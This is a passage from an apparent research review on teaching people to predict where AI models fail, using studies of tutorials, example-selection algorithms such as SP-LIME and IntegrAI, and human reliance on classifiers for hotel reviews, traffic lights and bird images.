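Practice with feedback combines seeing the model fail, seeing it succeed and having to predict which will happen. People who use an AI tool see some of its errors even without training. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) examines how such errors change people's willingness to use the tool. In a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and an analysis plan published beforehand, 577 US adults watched a tool attempt ten diagrams and predicted each result. The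 researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five of the ten, choosing either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

Average bids were 27 cents after one error in ten, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People noticed the errors but adjusted their bids only modestly. A bidder who cared only about average earnings and expected the same failure rate to continue would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. This comparison is rough because success also depended on the instructions participants wrote for the tool.

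Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple things seems unpredictable. The average bid was 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, not a significant difference (p = 0.16). The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect about as large as that of two extra errors. Easy errors did lower people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them, and an exploratory analysis found lower bids among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. The main results are average bids over diagrams of mixed difficulty, so they don't measure whether people learned where the tool was weak.

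Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found a clearer effect of the kind of error. They showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was highly accurate overall. For a question about which brand of car seat to buy, a near miss was advice on where to install the seat, and a stranger error was advice on baby food. After the stranger errors, 39% of parents chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the near misses. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI with weaknesses unlike a human's if they can see clearly where those weaknesses lie. Their diagrams made this easy because all the failures were at one end of the difficulty scale.

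People who can see a pattern do not always act on it, however. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave people 60 maths problems to assign to either a human or an AI. A colour marked each problem as one of two types. The AI solved 66% of each type, while humans solved 78% of one and 23% of the other. After each choice, participants learned whether their pick had solved the problem. When the AI seemed human-like, with a name and answers it appeared to type, only 55% of participants assigned both types correctly at the end, and another 34% gave every problem to the AI. When the same AI was presented as a "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%. Many people had apparently concluded that an AI able to solve problems that are hard for humans must also be better than humans at the easy ones.

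People also learn to predict a model's errors more easily when the errors follow a simple pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) built a game in which workers inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16, and ignoring Marvin earned nothing. The objects were abstract shapes, so workers could do well only by learning when Marvin failed. They improved with experience when Marvin failed on only one kind of object, but did worse when it failed on two kinds or when the objects had more features. These results may overstate how well people learn, because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones.

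When the model, Marvin, was wrong on 85% of one kind of object and 15% of everything else, workers barely improved, and only about half of their choices were the best available. They had little reason to keep trying to learn the pattern, since a worker who always ignored Marvin earned at most about a cent a round less than one who knew it. Still, most real models also make both concentrated and scattered errors.

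People can take a long time to find even a regular pattern in a model's errors. In one game, the model, Marvin, failed on every small circle and on nothing else. Bansal and colleagues describe how one worker learned to reject small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, learned to reject those too, and then made another mistake on a small red one. The worker needed about 45 rounds to settle on the rule. A teacher who knew the rule could have conveyed it with four objects, at least to someone looking for a rule of that form: a small red circle and a small blue circle on which Marvin was wrong, and a large red circle and a small red square on which it was right.

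## How are the lessons chosen, and does the choice matter?

Four objects could convey the rule about small circles because the teacher already knew it. Developers of real models usually don't know such a rule, so several research groups have written algorithms that score possible sets of examples and choose the best one. The algorithms differ mainly in whether they favour examples that show how the model works or examples that change what the overseer would otherwise do.

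### Covering the features that matter most

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining single predictions. For a text, LIME deletes words at random, records how the model's output changes, and uses the results to give each word a weight. The paper also proposed SP-LIME, a method for choosing which explained cases a person should look at.

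SP-LIME first gives each word an overall importance, the square root of its summed weights across all cases. A set of cases is then worth the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of its explanations:

coverage(V) = sum of I(j) over every word j that is highlighted in some case in V

A word counts once however often it appears, so a more varied selection scores higher. Suppose there are five hotel reviews, every highlighted word has a weight of 1, and the overseer has time for two reviews.

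| Review | Highlighted words |
|---|---|
| A | Chicago, husband |
| B | Chicago, bathroom |
| C | Chicago, bathroom |
| D | Chicago |
| E | location, luxury |

"Chicago" appears in four explanations, so its importance is 2. "Bathroom" gets 1.41 and the other words get 1 each. Reviews B and C score highest at 3.41, and the algorithm takes one of them, say B. After that, C and D add nothing, A adds 1 for "husband", and E adds 2. The algorithm takes E. Together, B and E cover every word except "husband".

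Finding the best set of cases is NP-hard, so SP-LIME adds whichever case increases coverage most at each step. This greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. The guarantee depends on diminishing returns (submodularity), meaning that a case never adds more coverage to a selection than it would add to a smaller part of that selection.

Ribeiro and colleagues found that this kind of selection, using a method called SP-LIME, helped people judge a model as a whole. They showed online workers two programs that classified messages as Christian or atheist. One scored 94.0% on the original test data but relied on irrelevant clues such as message headers, and scored 57.3% on new web pages. The other scored 88.6% on the test data and 69.0% on the new pages. Workers saw explanations of the programs' decisions on six messages, then said which program would do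 better in the real world. They chose correctly more often when SP-LIME had picked the messages than when the messages were picked at random, with 100 workers in each group.

Coverage suits the task of deciding whether to trust a model at all, because relying on even one absurd clue is a reason to distrust the whole model. But an overseer usually works with a model that is worth using, and has to tell which of the next cases it will get wrong. SP-LIME does not take into account whether the model got a case wrong when choosing which cases to show.

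Lai and colleagues adapted SP-LIME for their tutorials on fake hotel reviews because research shows that people remember material better when they see it again after a gap. In their version, a word counts only if it appears in two examples at least three places apart, such as the second and the fifth. This makes the order of the examples matter, and a ten-example lesson can cover fewer different words. The 63% guarantee no longer holds, because it requires diminishing returns, and here the first review containing "Chicago" adds nothing until a second one appears far enough away. In their experiment, people who studied random examples did about as well as people who studied examples chosen by either method.

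### Choosing examples for a particular overseer

Neither version of coverage takes the overseer into account, so a whole lesson can consist of cases the overseer would have handled correctly anyway. Mozannar and colleagues instead start from the overseer's habit and look for the examples that would correct it most.

Their learner drops that habit only for cases similar to a training example, so each lesson needs an example, the right decision for it (use the AI's answer or answer yourself), and a radius that sets how similar another case must be for the lesson to apply. If several lessons apply to a new case, the decision is made by a weighted vote, in which lessons from more similar examples count for more. One assumption of the model is that lessons affect only when people rely on the AI, not their own skill at the task.

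The algorithm works out the better decision for every past case by comparing the overseer's likely error with the AI's. It then tries each case as an example, with each possible radius, and keeps the combination that would prevent the most mistakes. It repeats this until the lesson is full.

Suppose eight cases are arranged in a row so that the most similar cases are next to each other, and the overseer's habit is to use the AI's answer every time.

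| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| Overseer's own answer | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

An overseer who follows habit makes five mistakes, on cases 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8. The best first lesson is case 4 with the advice "answer this yourself" and a radius of one step. It covers cases 3 to 5 and cuts the mistakes to two. The next lesson is case 7 with a radius of zero, which leaves one mistake. Case 8 isn't worth teaching even though the AI gets it wrong, because the overseer would get it wrong too.

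The lesson from case 4 works only if the overseer applies it within the right radius, which is one step either way. An overseer who does this makes two mistakes. One who applies it two steps either way also rejects the AI's correct answers to cases 2 and 6, and so makes four. An overseer who applies it to case 4 alone also makes four.

Mozannar and colleagues prove a guarantee much like SP-LIME's. If L is the number of mistakes the overseer makes, then

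L(greedy lessons) ≤ (1 − 1/e) × L(best lessons) + (1/e) × L(no lessons)

If habit alone produced 100 mistakes and the best possible set of nine lessons prevented 80 of them, the greedy choice would prevent at least 51.

The proof assumes that every radius contains only cases with the same right decision and that the overseer adopts exactly that radius. Under those conditions, no lesson can do harm and overlapping lessons never disagree, so returns diminish as they do in SP-LIME. The two-step reading of case 4 does not meet these conditions, and it turns two good decisions into bad ones. The guarantee also covers only the past cases from which the algorithm chose the lessons, not the overseer's performance on new ones.

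Simulations show how much the method depends on knowing the overseer. Mozannar and colleagues simulated overseers who learned exactly as modelled, were better than the AI on average, and relied on it too much. Without lessons, these overseers were 16.7 percentage points less accurate than they would have been if they had decided perfectly when to rely on the AI. The table shows the gap that remained after 30 lessons.

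| What the teacher knew | Gap to perfect decisions |
|---|---|
| Overseer's habit and where the overseer makes errors | 6.4 points |
| Everything except the habit | 6.9 points |
| Everything except where the overseer makes errors | 13.5 points |
| Neither, and the overseer learned each radius imprecisely | 15.1 points |

A teacher could manage without knowing the habit, but lost most of the benefit without knowing where the overseer was weak. Estimates of the overseer's error rates could still be off by 25 percentage points without a noticeable loss.

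Careful selection also matters less when there is time for more examples. In a simulation with photographs of ten kinds of object, four chosen examples raised accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, while eight random examples raised it to 95.3%. With 14 examples, a standard clustering method that picks typical cases did as well as the greedy algorithm, at 96.5%.

### Testing the lessons on people

Mozannar and colleagues then tried the method with 150 online workers, who answered questions from two short Wikipedia passages and often had to combine facts from both. The researchers made the task harder by removing one of the relevant sentences, though never the one containing the answer.

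The researchers first looked for failure patterns in one of the best available models for these questions, comparing its accuracy on 6,947 of them by length, topic, question word and several other features. Only a few small groups stood out, such as questions about what two people or places have "in common". That left little to teach, so they simulated an AI instead. They sorted the questions into 11 topics, including plants, soccer and politics, and made the AI always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. The experiment therefore tested whether people can learn a very clear-cut failure pattern, which the earlier search suggests real models may not have.

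In each of the nine lessons, the worker answered a question or let the AI answer it, then learned the correct answer and what the AI had said. The worker next saw two contrasting questions, one just inside the lesson's radius and one just outside it, and a list of words typical of the questions inside. Finally, the worker wrote down a rule, which stayed on the screen during the test.

One lesson started from a question about which of two plant genera is native to more continents. The contrasting questions were about clementines, which the AI got wrong, and an aquifer in Nebraska, which it got right. The typical words included "shrubs", "genus" and "flowering". In Mozannar and colleagues' sample rule, the AI is bad at chemistry and flowers but not at geology or geography. The AI's actual weakness was just plants. The chemistry probably came from the clementine question, which mentioned citric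 acid, so a contrasting example can also mislead.

The workers then took a test of 15 questions, seven of which the AI would get right. One group of 50 had taken the lessons just described, and a second group of 50 had taken lessons based on LIME. Both groups could answer a question themselves or hand it to the AI, but they could not see its answer first. The remaining 50 had no lessons but saw the AI's answer to each question before deciding. The scores below give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. The AI alone scored 46.7.

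| | Greedy lessons | LIME lessons | No lessons, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Score when answering themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Score when using the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Share of questions given to the AI | 55% | 45% | 49% |

People with the greedy lessons did about as well overall as untrained people who could see the AI's answers. They scored ten points higher when they answered for themselves and seven points lower when they used the AI, and both differences were statistically significant.

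The lower score shows how little the lessons helped people decide when to use the AI. The AI's wrong answers earned almost nothing, so a person who handed over questions at random would have scored about 47 on the questions it would get wrong. Trained people scored 51. Given the share of questions they handed over, this implies that they used the AI on about 60% of the questions it would get right and 51% of those it would get wrong. Untrained people, who could inspect the answer, used it on about 61% and 39% respectively.

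The ten-point gain is also hard to interpret. Mozannar and colleagues point out that people who can see the AI's answer may press the AI's button whenever they agree with it, to avoid marking the answer in the text themselves. That would move easy questions into the "using the AI" row and leave the hard ones in the row above. The experiment had no group that received neither lessons nor a view of the AI's answers, so it can't show how much the lessons improved on no training.

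### Who drew the right lesson

Because the AI's failures followed topics exactly, the researchers could check whether each worker's written rules were correct without looking at test scores. Of the 50 workers with the greedy lessons, 25 identified the right topics. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the form of the question. One of these workers said the AI struggled with "multi-faceted questions about continental species". The other 11 wrote something irrelevant.

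The 25 people who wrote correct rules scored 62.8 overall, and the rest scored 53.5 (p = 0.01). The lesson may have helped those who understood it, but people who read carefully enough to find the rule would probably have scored higher anyway. Even these 25 often failed to apply their rules. The AI scored only 53 on the questions they handed to it, although the rules were on the screen beside each question.

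Of the 50 people with LIME lessons, 14 found the right rules, significantly fewer than the 25 who did so with lessons chosen by the greedy algorithm (p = 0.02). This doesn't show that the greedy algorithm picked better examples, because the two courses differed in other ways, any of which could explain the result. The LIME group saw no contrasting questions and no list of typical words. They also worked through nine of their 18 examples and only read the other nine.

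The nine lessons came from nine different topics, so two topics were not taught. Trained people scored 56.8 on taught topics and 70.9 on untaught ones, but untrained people showed a similar gap, 56.0 against 72.9, so the untaught topics were easier. Scores when people used the AI are more informative. Trained people then scored 51.4 on taught topics and 43.0 on untaught ones, while untrained people scored about the same on both. The learner model predicts this pattern, since people without a relevant lesson go back to their habit. However, there were few questions on the untaught topics, and the difference was not statistically significant.

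### Having a language model write the lesson

Half of the trained workers could not put the pattern into words, so the obvious next step was to describe it for them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces IntegrAI, a system that finds groups of cases where people misjudge the AI and has a language model describe each group.

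IntegrAI starts with data on what untrained people answer on their own in each case and whether they rely on the AI when they have it. In the main study, 25 people supplied this data by judging road photographs with and without the AI's help. IntegrAI therefore measures the habit that the earlier method could only assume.

A neural network then turns each case into a point in a space where similar cases lie close together. For photographs, the researchers used CLIP, which places images and sentences in the same space, with each sentence near the pictures it describes. IntegrAI looks for a region of this space where following one rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would lead to fewer mistakes than people's habit. The gain from a region is the number of mistakes people make there by habit, minus the number they would make by following the rule. If habit produces 14 mistakes on 40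 photographs and using the AI would produce six, the gain is eight.

The algorithm gradually adjusts the region's centre, size and shape to increase the gain. It penalises regions that are too small or too large, and regions where too many cases need the opposite decision. It then treats the new rule as part of the overseer's behaviour and searches for the next region. Allowing some exceptions in a region makes patterns easier to find in a real model, but it drops the condition that the earlier guarantee depends on.

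To describe a region, IntegrAI gives a language model short captions of 15 cases inside the region and five outside it, and prompts the model to write a sentence that separates the two groups. It places this sentence in the same space as the cases and picks two counterexamples, the case outside the region that fits the sentence best and the case inside that fits it worst. The language model then receives the captions of these two cases and writes a new description.

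In one example, the region contained photographs of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned highways, night and various kinds of weather, but not the lack of traffic, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The search for counterexamples found a photograph outside the region that showed a city street at night with many cars. After two rounds, the description specified a clear and uncongested highway.

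Mozannar and colleagues tested each part of the system separately, with mixed results. They calculated the error rate that would remain if people followed the rules for ten regions perfectly. For traffic lights, it was 17.8% with IntegrAI's regions and about 19% with those of three other algorithms. On three other datasets, IntegrAI and the best other algorithm were within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

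The researchers also planted known strengths and weaknesses in simulated people and AIs to see whether the algorithm would find them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the algorithm scored 0.02 and 0.07 on two sets of photographs and 0.17 on exam questions. So a region can help reduce errors without matching the real cause of the failures, and a fluent description of it may mislead the overseer about why the AI fails.

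The descriptions did better. When the right answer was a single object, such as "apple", the language model wrote "fruit" if it saw only cases inside the region and "apple" if it also saw cases outside. On average, though, adding outside cases made little difference. Similarity to the correct word was 65% without them, 67% with them, and 68% after ten rounds of counterexamples, each with a margin of error of about three points. An earlier system called SEAL scored 44%.

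### The traffic-light study

In the main experiment, people looked at blurred photographs taken from cars and decided whether each one contained a traffic light. An image-recognition model gave its answer, a confidence score, and a box around any light it found. Each group had 50 people, and each person judged 20 photographs per condition.

Everyone first read a card about the model. It listed the average accuracy of the model and of people, and the model's accuracy on several kinds of photograph, such as 90% on those with more than five traffic lights and 62% on those with one to four. The groups "without lessons" had therefore already received some training about the model's failures.

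In each IntegrAI lesson, people judged a photograph from one region and found out whether they and the model had been right. They then read a description of the region and advice to use or ignore the model there, and could browse other photographs from it. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. Another group had lessons based on regions from DOMINO, an algorithm that looks for concentrations of a model's errors. During the test, some people also saw recommendations that named the photograph's region and gave the advice for it.

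| | Accuracy | Adjusted p | Used the AI's answer | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 0.272 | – | – |
| People alone | 78.5% | 0.455 | – | 5.4 |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | – | 17% | 7.8 |
| After IntegrAI lessons | 82.6% | 0.042 | 26% | 5.9 |
| After DOMINO lessons | 80.4% | 0.261 | 24% | 6.8 |
| After IntegrAI lessons, with recommendations | 79.9% | 0.268 | 67% | 7.6 |
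| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 0.206 | 21% | 8.7 |

The p-values are for comparisons with people who had the AI but no lessons, adjusted for the number of comparisons. Only the IntegrAI lessons improved accuracy significantly, by 5.4 percentage points. People who had taken them were also faster, and they were more than three points more accurate than either the AI alone or people alone. This is stronger evidence for training than the question-answering experiment, because the model was real and both groups could see its answers. But the result is only just significant at the usual threshold, and a parallel study with exam questions found no benefit from lessons. Mozannar and colleagues also report only overall accuracy, so it isn't clear whether people caught more of the model's errors or rejected fewer of its correct answers.

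The weaker result for the DOMINO lessons doesn't support the researchers' inference that the gain came from IntegrAI's regions and not just from practice. The two kinds of lesson differed by 2.2 points, and each average had a standard error of about 1.3 or 1.4 points, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. People in the DOMINO group also never saw a description of the region or the advice for it. They only judged photographs and learned whether they and the model were right. If the gap is real, it could come from the written descriptions as easily as from the choice of regions.

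Recommendations during the test did not help people who had already taken the lessons. Their accuracy was 79.9% with recommendations, close to the AI's own 79.0%, and 82.6% without. With recommendations, they took longer over each photograph and used the AI's answer on two-thirds of them, up from about a quarter. They may have followed the advice instead of their own judgement, and so lost the advantage they had gained from the lessons.

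## Does teaching people a model's patterns help them judge cases?

The traffic-light lessons told people when to use a model and when to ignore it. Lai and colleagues had earlier tried teaching people a model's own patterns, hoping this would help them judge cases better. Their 2020 experiments mostly used a model that was simple even then, so they are better evidence about how people learn than about current AI.

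The task was to spot fake reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. The researchers used 800 genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and 800 fake ones by online workers who had only imagined a stay. They trained a linear classifier, which adds up fixed weights for individual words, on 80% of the reviews. It classified 86.3% of the other 20% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Anyone can look up the weights in such a model, but they are hard to interpret. In one fake review, the writer thanks the hotel for a gorgeous, tidy room and promises to come back. The words that counted most towards "fake" were "ask", "back", "be", "Chicago", "I", "my" and "will", while "on", "that" and "very" counted towards "genuine". None of these is an obvious sign of lying, and even "Chicago" makes sense as a clue only to someone who knows that people who invent a stay tend to name the city.

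### Guidelines and worked examples

Lai and colleagues prepared two kinds of lesson. One was a page of six guidelines they paraphrased from earlier research on fake reviews. According to the guidelines, fake reviews focus more on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, and use more emotional words, verbs and superlatives. Genuine reviews are more concrete, especially about space, with words like "small", "bathroom" and "location". People had to spend at least 30 seconds on the page.

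The other lesson had ten worked examples. For each one, people first judged the review. They then saw the correct answer and the model's answer, with the ten most important words in red if they pointed to "fake" and green if they pointed to "genuine". Darker shades marked stronger weights. The researchers picked the ten reviews at random or with one of two algorithms designed to cover the model's important words. They also tried a combined lesson, with the guidelines before and after a set of chosen examples.

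In Experiment 1, 480 online workers took one of these five lessons or none, then judged 20 new reviews without help. Accuracy was around 60% after every kind of lesson. All five trained groups did better on average than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant only for the guidelines (p = 0.02) and the random examples (p = 0.007). No lesson was significantly better than another, though with 80 people in each group, differences of a few points could have gone undetected.

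People's opinions of the lessons were a poor guide to how well the lessons worked. The combined lesson was the most popular, and 90% of those who took it called it helpful, but its advantage over no lesson was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

Trained people got about 12 of the 20 test reviews right, while someone who copied the model's answers would have got about 17. The trained people's score of 60% is about a quarter of the way from guessing to the model's accuracy.

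### Adding highlights

Lai and colleagues suspected that people could not remember so many patterns after a short lesson. In Experiment 2, another 480 people took the combined lesson and then each judged 20 reviews with one of six levels of help. These ranged from no help to a display with highlights, the model's answer, the guidelines and a statement that the model was about 86% accurate.

Single-colour highlights, which showed the important words but not which answer each word supported, did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.67). Red and green highlights raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70% (p < 0.001). Adding the model's answer to these produced no significant further gain, and neither did adding the guidelines or the accuracy statement.

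Lai and colleagues counted this in favour of the tutorials, because trained people could do well without seeing the model's answer and so had more control over the decision. But the red and green highlights nearly reveal that answer. Someone could often work it out by comparing the amounts of red and green, without understanding any of the words. The review about the gorgeous room, for example, had seven red words and three green ones, and the model had classified it as fake.

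Experiment 2 also had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the lesson contributed. A third experiment compared trained and untrained people who saw highlights, and the trained people scored higher. But the best scores in Experiment 2 were not much better than those of Lai and Tan's participants, who had seen only three worked examples.

Even at 70% accuracy, people got about 14 of the 20 reviews right, three fewer than if they had accepted every answer from the model. Of the 320 people who saw red and green highlights, 26 (8.1%) outscored the model, compared with 0.4% of participants in Experiment 1. Lai and colleagues saw this as a hopeful sign, but luck could explain much of it. By a rough calculation, someone who is right 70% of the time would beat this model on 20 reviews in 2% to 7% of attempts, depending on how often the person and the model make the same mistakes.

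### Words without reasons

Before the main experiments, Lai and colleagues interviewed 16 graduate students while they took a lesson and judged reviews aloud. All eight students who had the guidelines remembered and used a few of the rules. Of the 12 who had worked examples, seven relied on memorised words or simple matching. One of them summed up the lesson as "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive".

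All 12 students who saw examples were confused about why the model had highlighted particular words, and made up reasons to help them remember. Some were close to the published guidelines, such as the idea that a review is suspicious if it contains nothing specific. Others had little to do with the lesson. One student decided that nobody would bother to write a genuine review longer than five lines.

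Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, looked for the reasons that the tutorials had left out. They gave four language models a list of 30 words that separate fake from genuine reviews and asked them to suggest why. For "Chicago", the suggested pattern was that fake reviews rely on prominent place and brand names. Qu and colleagues think that people who invent a stay often write out a hotel's full name, including the city.

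If this explanation is right, city names should also be signs of fake reviews in other cities. In reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, the names of those cities were among the strongest signs of a fake. A classifier that had learned individual words from the Chicago reviews classified 74% of these new reviews correctly. When Qu and colleagues also gave it scores for how well each review matched the broader patterns, it classified 78% correctly.

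In an experiment with 220 people, those who learned the broader patterns were significantly better at spotting fake reviews on their own than those who saw only highlighted words. Qu and colleagues then interviewed eight people who had judged reviews first with highlighted words and then with the patterns as well. All eight had found the words alone confusing. With the patterns, they thought about the style of a review as a whole, and most accepted some of the patterns and rejected others. Since everyone saw the words first, practice may account for some of this change.

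Language models had suggested the patterns, so the patterns could have been plausible but false. To check, Qu and colleagues had the same models classify the reviews with and without the patterns. The patterns raised accuracy by two to five percentage points, which suggests that they are real but weak. Even with them, none of the four models, which included GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025, reached 70% accuracy. The simple word-counting classifier from 2020 was much more accurate.

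### Lessons without errors

Experiments 1 and 2 measured how often people judged reviews correctly, not how often they caught the model's errors. The model makes about three errors in 20 reviews. Someone who judges 14 of the 20 correctly, for an accuracy of 70%, could have caught all three errors and rejected six correct answers, or caught no errors and rejected three correct answers.

An appendix to the study reports a more informative result. People in Experiment 2 trusted the model's correct predictions significantly more than its wrong ones. If trust here means agreeing with the model, as it did in Lai and Tan's earlier work, trained people could to some extent tell correct answers from wrong ones. Lai and Tan had found no such significant difference among people who saw the model's label and highlights without a tutorial. This comparison is only suggestive because the results come from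 separate experiments.

The tutorial included no examples of the model's errors, because the model had classified all ten reviews in it correctly. A model with 86.3% accuracy gets ten reviews in a row right 23% of the time. But the tutorial therefore lacked the most useful kind of example for an overseer, such as a genuine review that the model calls fake because it mentions Chicago. Seeing only correct answers might also have led people to trust the model too much. The experiments can't show whether it did, because people in Experiment 1 never saw the model's answers during the test, and everyone in Experiment 2 took the same tutorial.

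A study of first impressions offers some indirect evidence. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, had 110 students use a video-search program to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the program recognised well, and four involved things it often got wrong. Students who started with the rules it handled well made more mistakes about the rules overall, apparently because they relied on the program too much. Those who started with the other four made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well the program recognised the things it was good at.

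Some students saw explanations showing which parts of a video the program had used and how confident it was, but they made about as many mistakes as the others. They also felt more sure of their predictions about what the program would find, though these were right 60% of the time with or without explanations. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

Whether people notice early errors depends on what they know. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 111 people 40 pictures of insects and similar animals with labels from a simulated classifier, which got 21 of them wrong. Some people saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. Among those who had studied entomology, seeing the errors first led to lasting distrust. Eleven of the 27 people in this group who did so said they never came to trust the system,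 although it made no mistakes later on. Novices trusted the system in either order and overestimated its accuracy, because they couldn't recognise the errors and nobody pointed them out.

Most people who read hotel reviews, like those novices, can't tell the model's wrong answers from its right ones, so a lesson has to identify the errors as well as include them. Nourani and colleagues recommend showing novices errors and explaining them.

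Later experiments with more people found much weaker effects of order. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) had 713 people check boxes that an imaginary program had drawn around blurred faces, and move any that were in the wrong place. In the first of two experiments, the program got better during the session, got worse, or stayed the same, but made the same number of errors overall. The three groups corrected the boxes about equally accurately and gave the program similar ratings. The clearest effect was on difficult pictures with a misplaced box, where the final boxes of people who saw most of the errors early overlapped with the program's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups.

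The second experiment had two sessions, and people believed the program had been updated in between. The program's accuracy in the first session did not affect how much they agreed with it in the second. These results are more reassuring for tasks like finding a face, which people can do themselves even when the picture is blurred, than for spotting fake reviews, where people have little besides the model's reputation to go on. All these experiments included plenty of errors, so none tested the effect of showing people only the model's successes.

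However, adding errors to a lesson does not guarantee a better result. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tested such a lesson on 234 people, using the same hotel reviews. Everyone judged ten reviews before the training and ten after. For each review, they first gave their own answer, then saw the model's answer with highlights and could change their mind. The model was right on eight of every ten. The training used eight more reviews, four of which the model got wrong. People corrected the highlights, said whether the model was right, and were then told whether it was.

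| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the model's answer after disagreeing | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when the model was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the model was wrong | 64% | 61% |

People relied on the model less after the training, but they were no better at resisting its errors. They switched less often even when switching would have corrected a mistake. The training may not have caused the whole decline, since He and colleagues found no significant difference between the trained groups and a group that judged the same eight reviews without feedback. Tiredness could have contributed, as the session lasted 51 minutes on average.

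The design of the lesson may explain why it didn't help. The model was wrong on half of the training reviews but only a fifth of the test reviews, so the lesson made it look worse than it was. People had underestimated it even before the training, guessing it was right on about six reviews in ten. He and colleagues also did not build the eight training reviews around a failure pattern, so people could learn that the model made mistakes but not where to expect them.

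### Telling people where the model fails

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people how often an AI failed on particular kinds of case. They showed this information beside the relevant cases as people decided, so it was real-time help and not training. But unlike highlights and written reasons, it described the AI's track record.

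The study had 225 online workers, each of whom did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, naming the scene in a satellite image, or identifying a bird. They worked alone, with an AI's answers, or with the AI's answers and its failure rates, which made nine groups of 25. The AI was simulated so that the researchers could decide where it failed. Each person judged 30 cases. Twenty were ordinary, and the AI got 19 of these right. The other ten were of two kinds that the AI handled badly, getting two out of five right on one kind and one out of five on the other. A typical message about failure rates said that the AI was 20% accurate for this type of case, or that it confused two classes 80% of the time.

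| Task | Weak kinds of case | Effect of failure rates on accuracy for these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | No significant effect on either |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant effect on either |
| Birds | Cactus and house wrens; red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers | Improvement on woodpeckers only |

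The woodpeckers are the clearest case of people catching errors because they knew which mistakes the AI tended to make. People could tell the two species apart when they worked alone. They did significantly worse when they saw the AI's answers, because they accepted its mistakes. Their accuracy recovered when they also saw how often the AI confused the two birds. This was only one of the six weak kinds, and each person saw five woodpeckers, but the difference between the groups (p = 0.002) would remain significant after a correction for the nine comparisons of this type.

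Knowing the failure rate should have been even more useful for the hotel reviews. There are only two possible answers, so if the AI is right on 20% of a certain kind of review, reversing its answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who did this for both weak kinds and accepted every other answer would have scored 26 out of 30, compared with the AI's 22. People did not do this, and Cabrera and colleagues suggest that they did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. They could look again at a picture of a woodpecker, but for a review they had only the failure rate to rely on.

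For the satellite images, by contrast, people working alone got about 90% right and noticed the AI's mistakes without a warning, so the messages could not help much.

Over all 30 cases, people who saw the failure rates did about 14 percentage points better on reviews, and eight points better on birds, than people working alone. On birds, they also did better than the AI. But they did not do significantly better overall in any of the three tasks than people who saw only the AI's answers. That comparison isolates the effect of the messages.

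Much of the improvement came from the ordinary cases, which had no message. People who were given failure rates relied more on the AI in these cases, where it was right 95% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues think that once people knew where the AI was weak, it seemed more dependable everywhere else. If so, teaching failure patterns could also reduce how often overseers reject correct answers, which was the problem with He and colleagues' training.

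The experiment may overstate the benefit of the messages. Cabrera and colleagues told every participant who had an AI that it was 90% accurate, when it was right on 73% of the cases. Only the group given failure rates received anything to correct this false figure. Overseers who begin with an accurate estimate of a model's accuracy might benefit less from the messages.

People who saw the failure rates also improved during the test. On the hotel reviews, they began at about the same level as people who saw only the AI's answers, then gained roughly 0.6 percentage points with each review, or 18 points over the whole test. On birds, they improved about half as fast. Reading the messages case by case may therefore have trained them. Cabrera and colleagues never took the messages away, so it isn't clear whether people had learned the failure patterns or had only become better at using the messages.

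## Does the gain survive when the model is more accurate and harder to interpret?

The linear classifier behind the hotel-review tutorials gives each word one fixed weight, so its patterns are about as easy to display as any model's. In a third experiment, Lai and colleagues compared it with BERT, a neural network that was among the best language models of its day. BERT processes each word in the context of the words around it. It classified 90.9% of the test reviews correctly, against 86.3% for the linear classifier.

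### Training with two models

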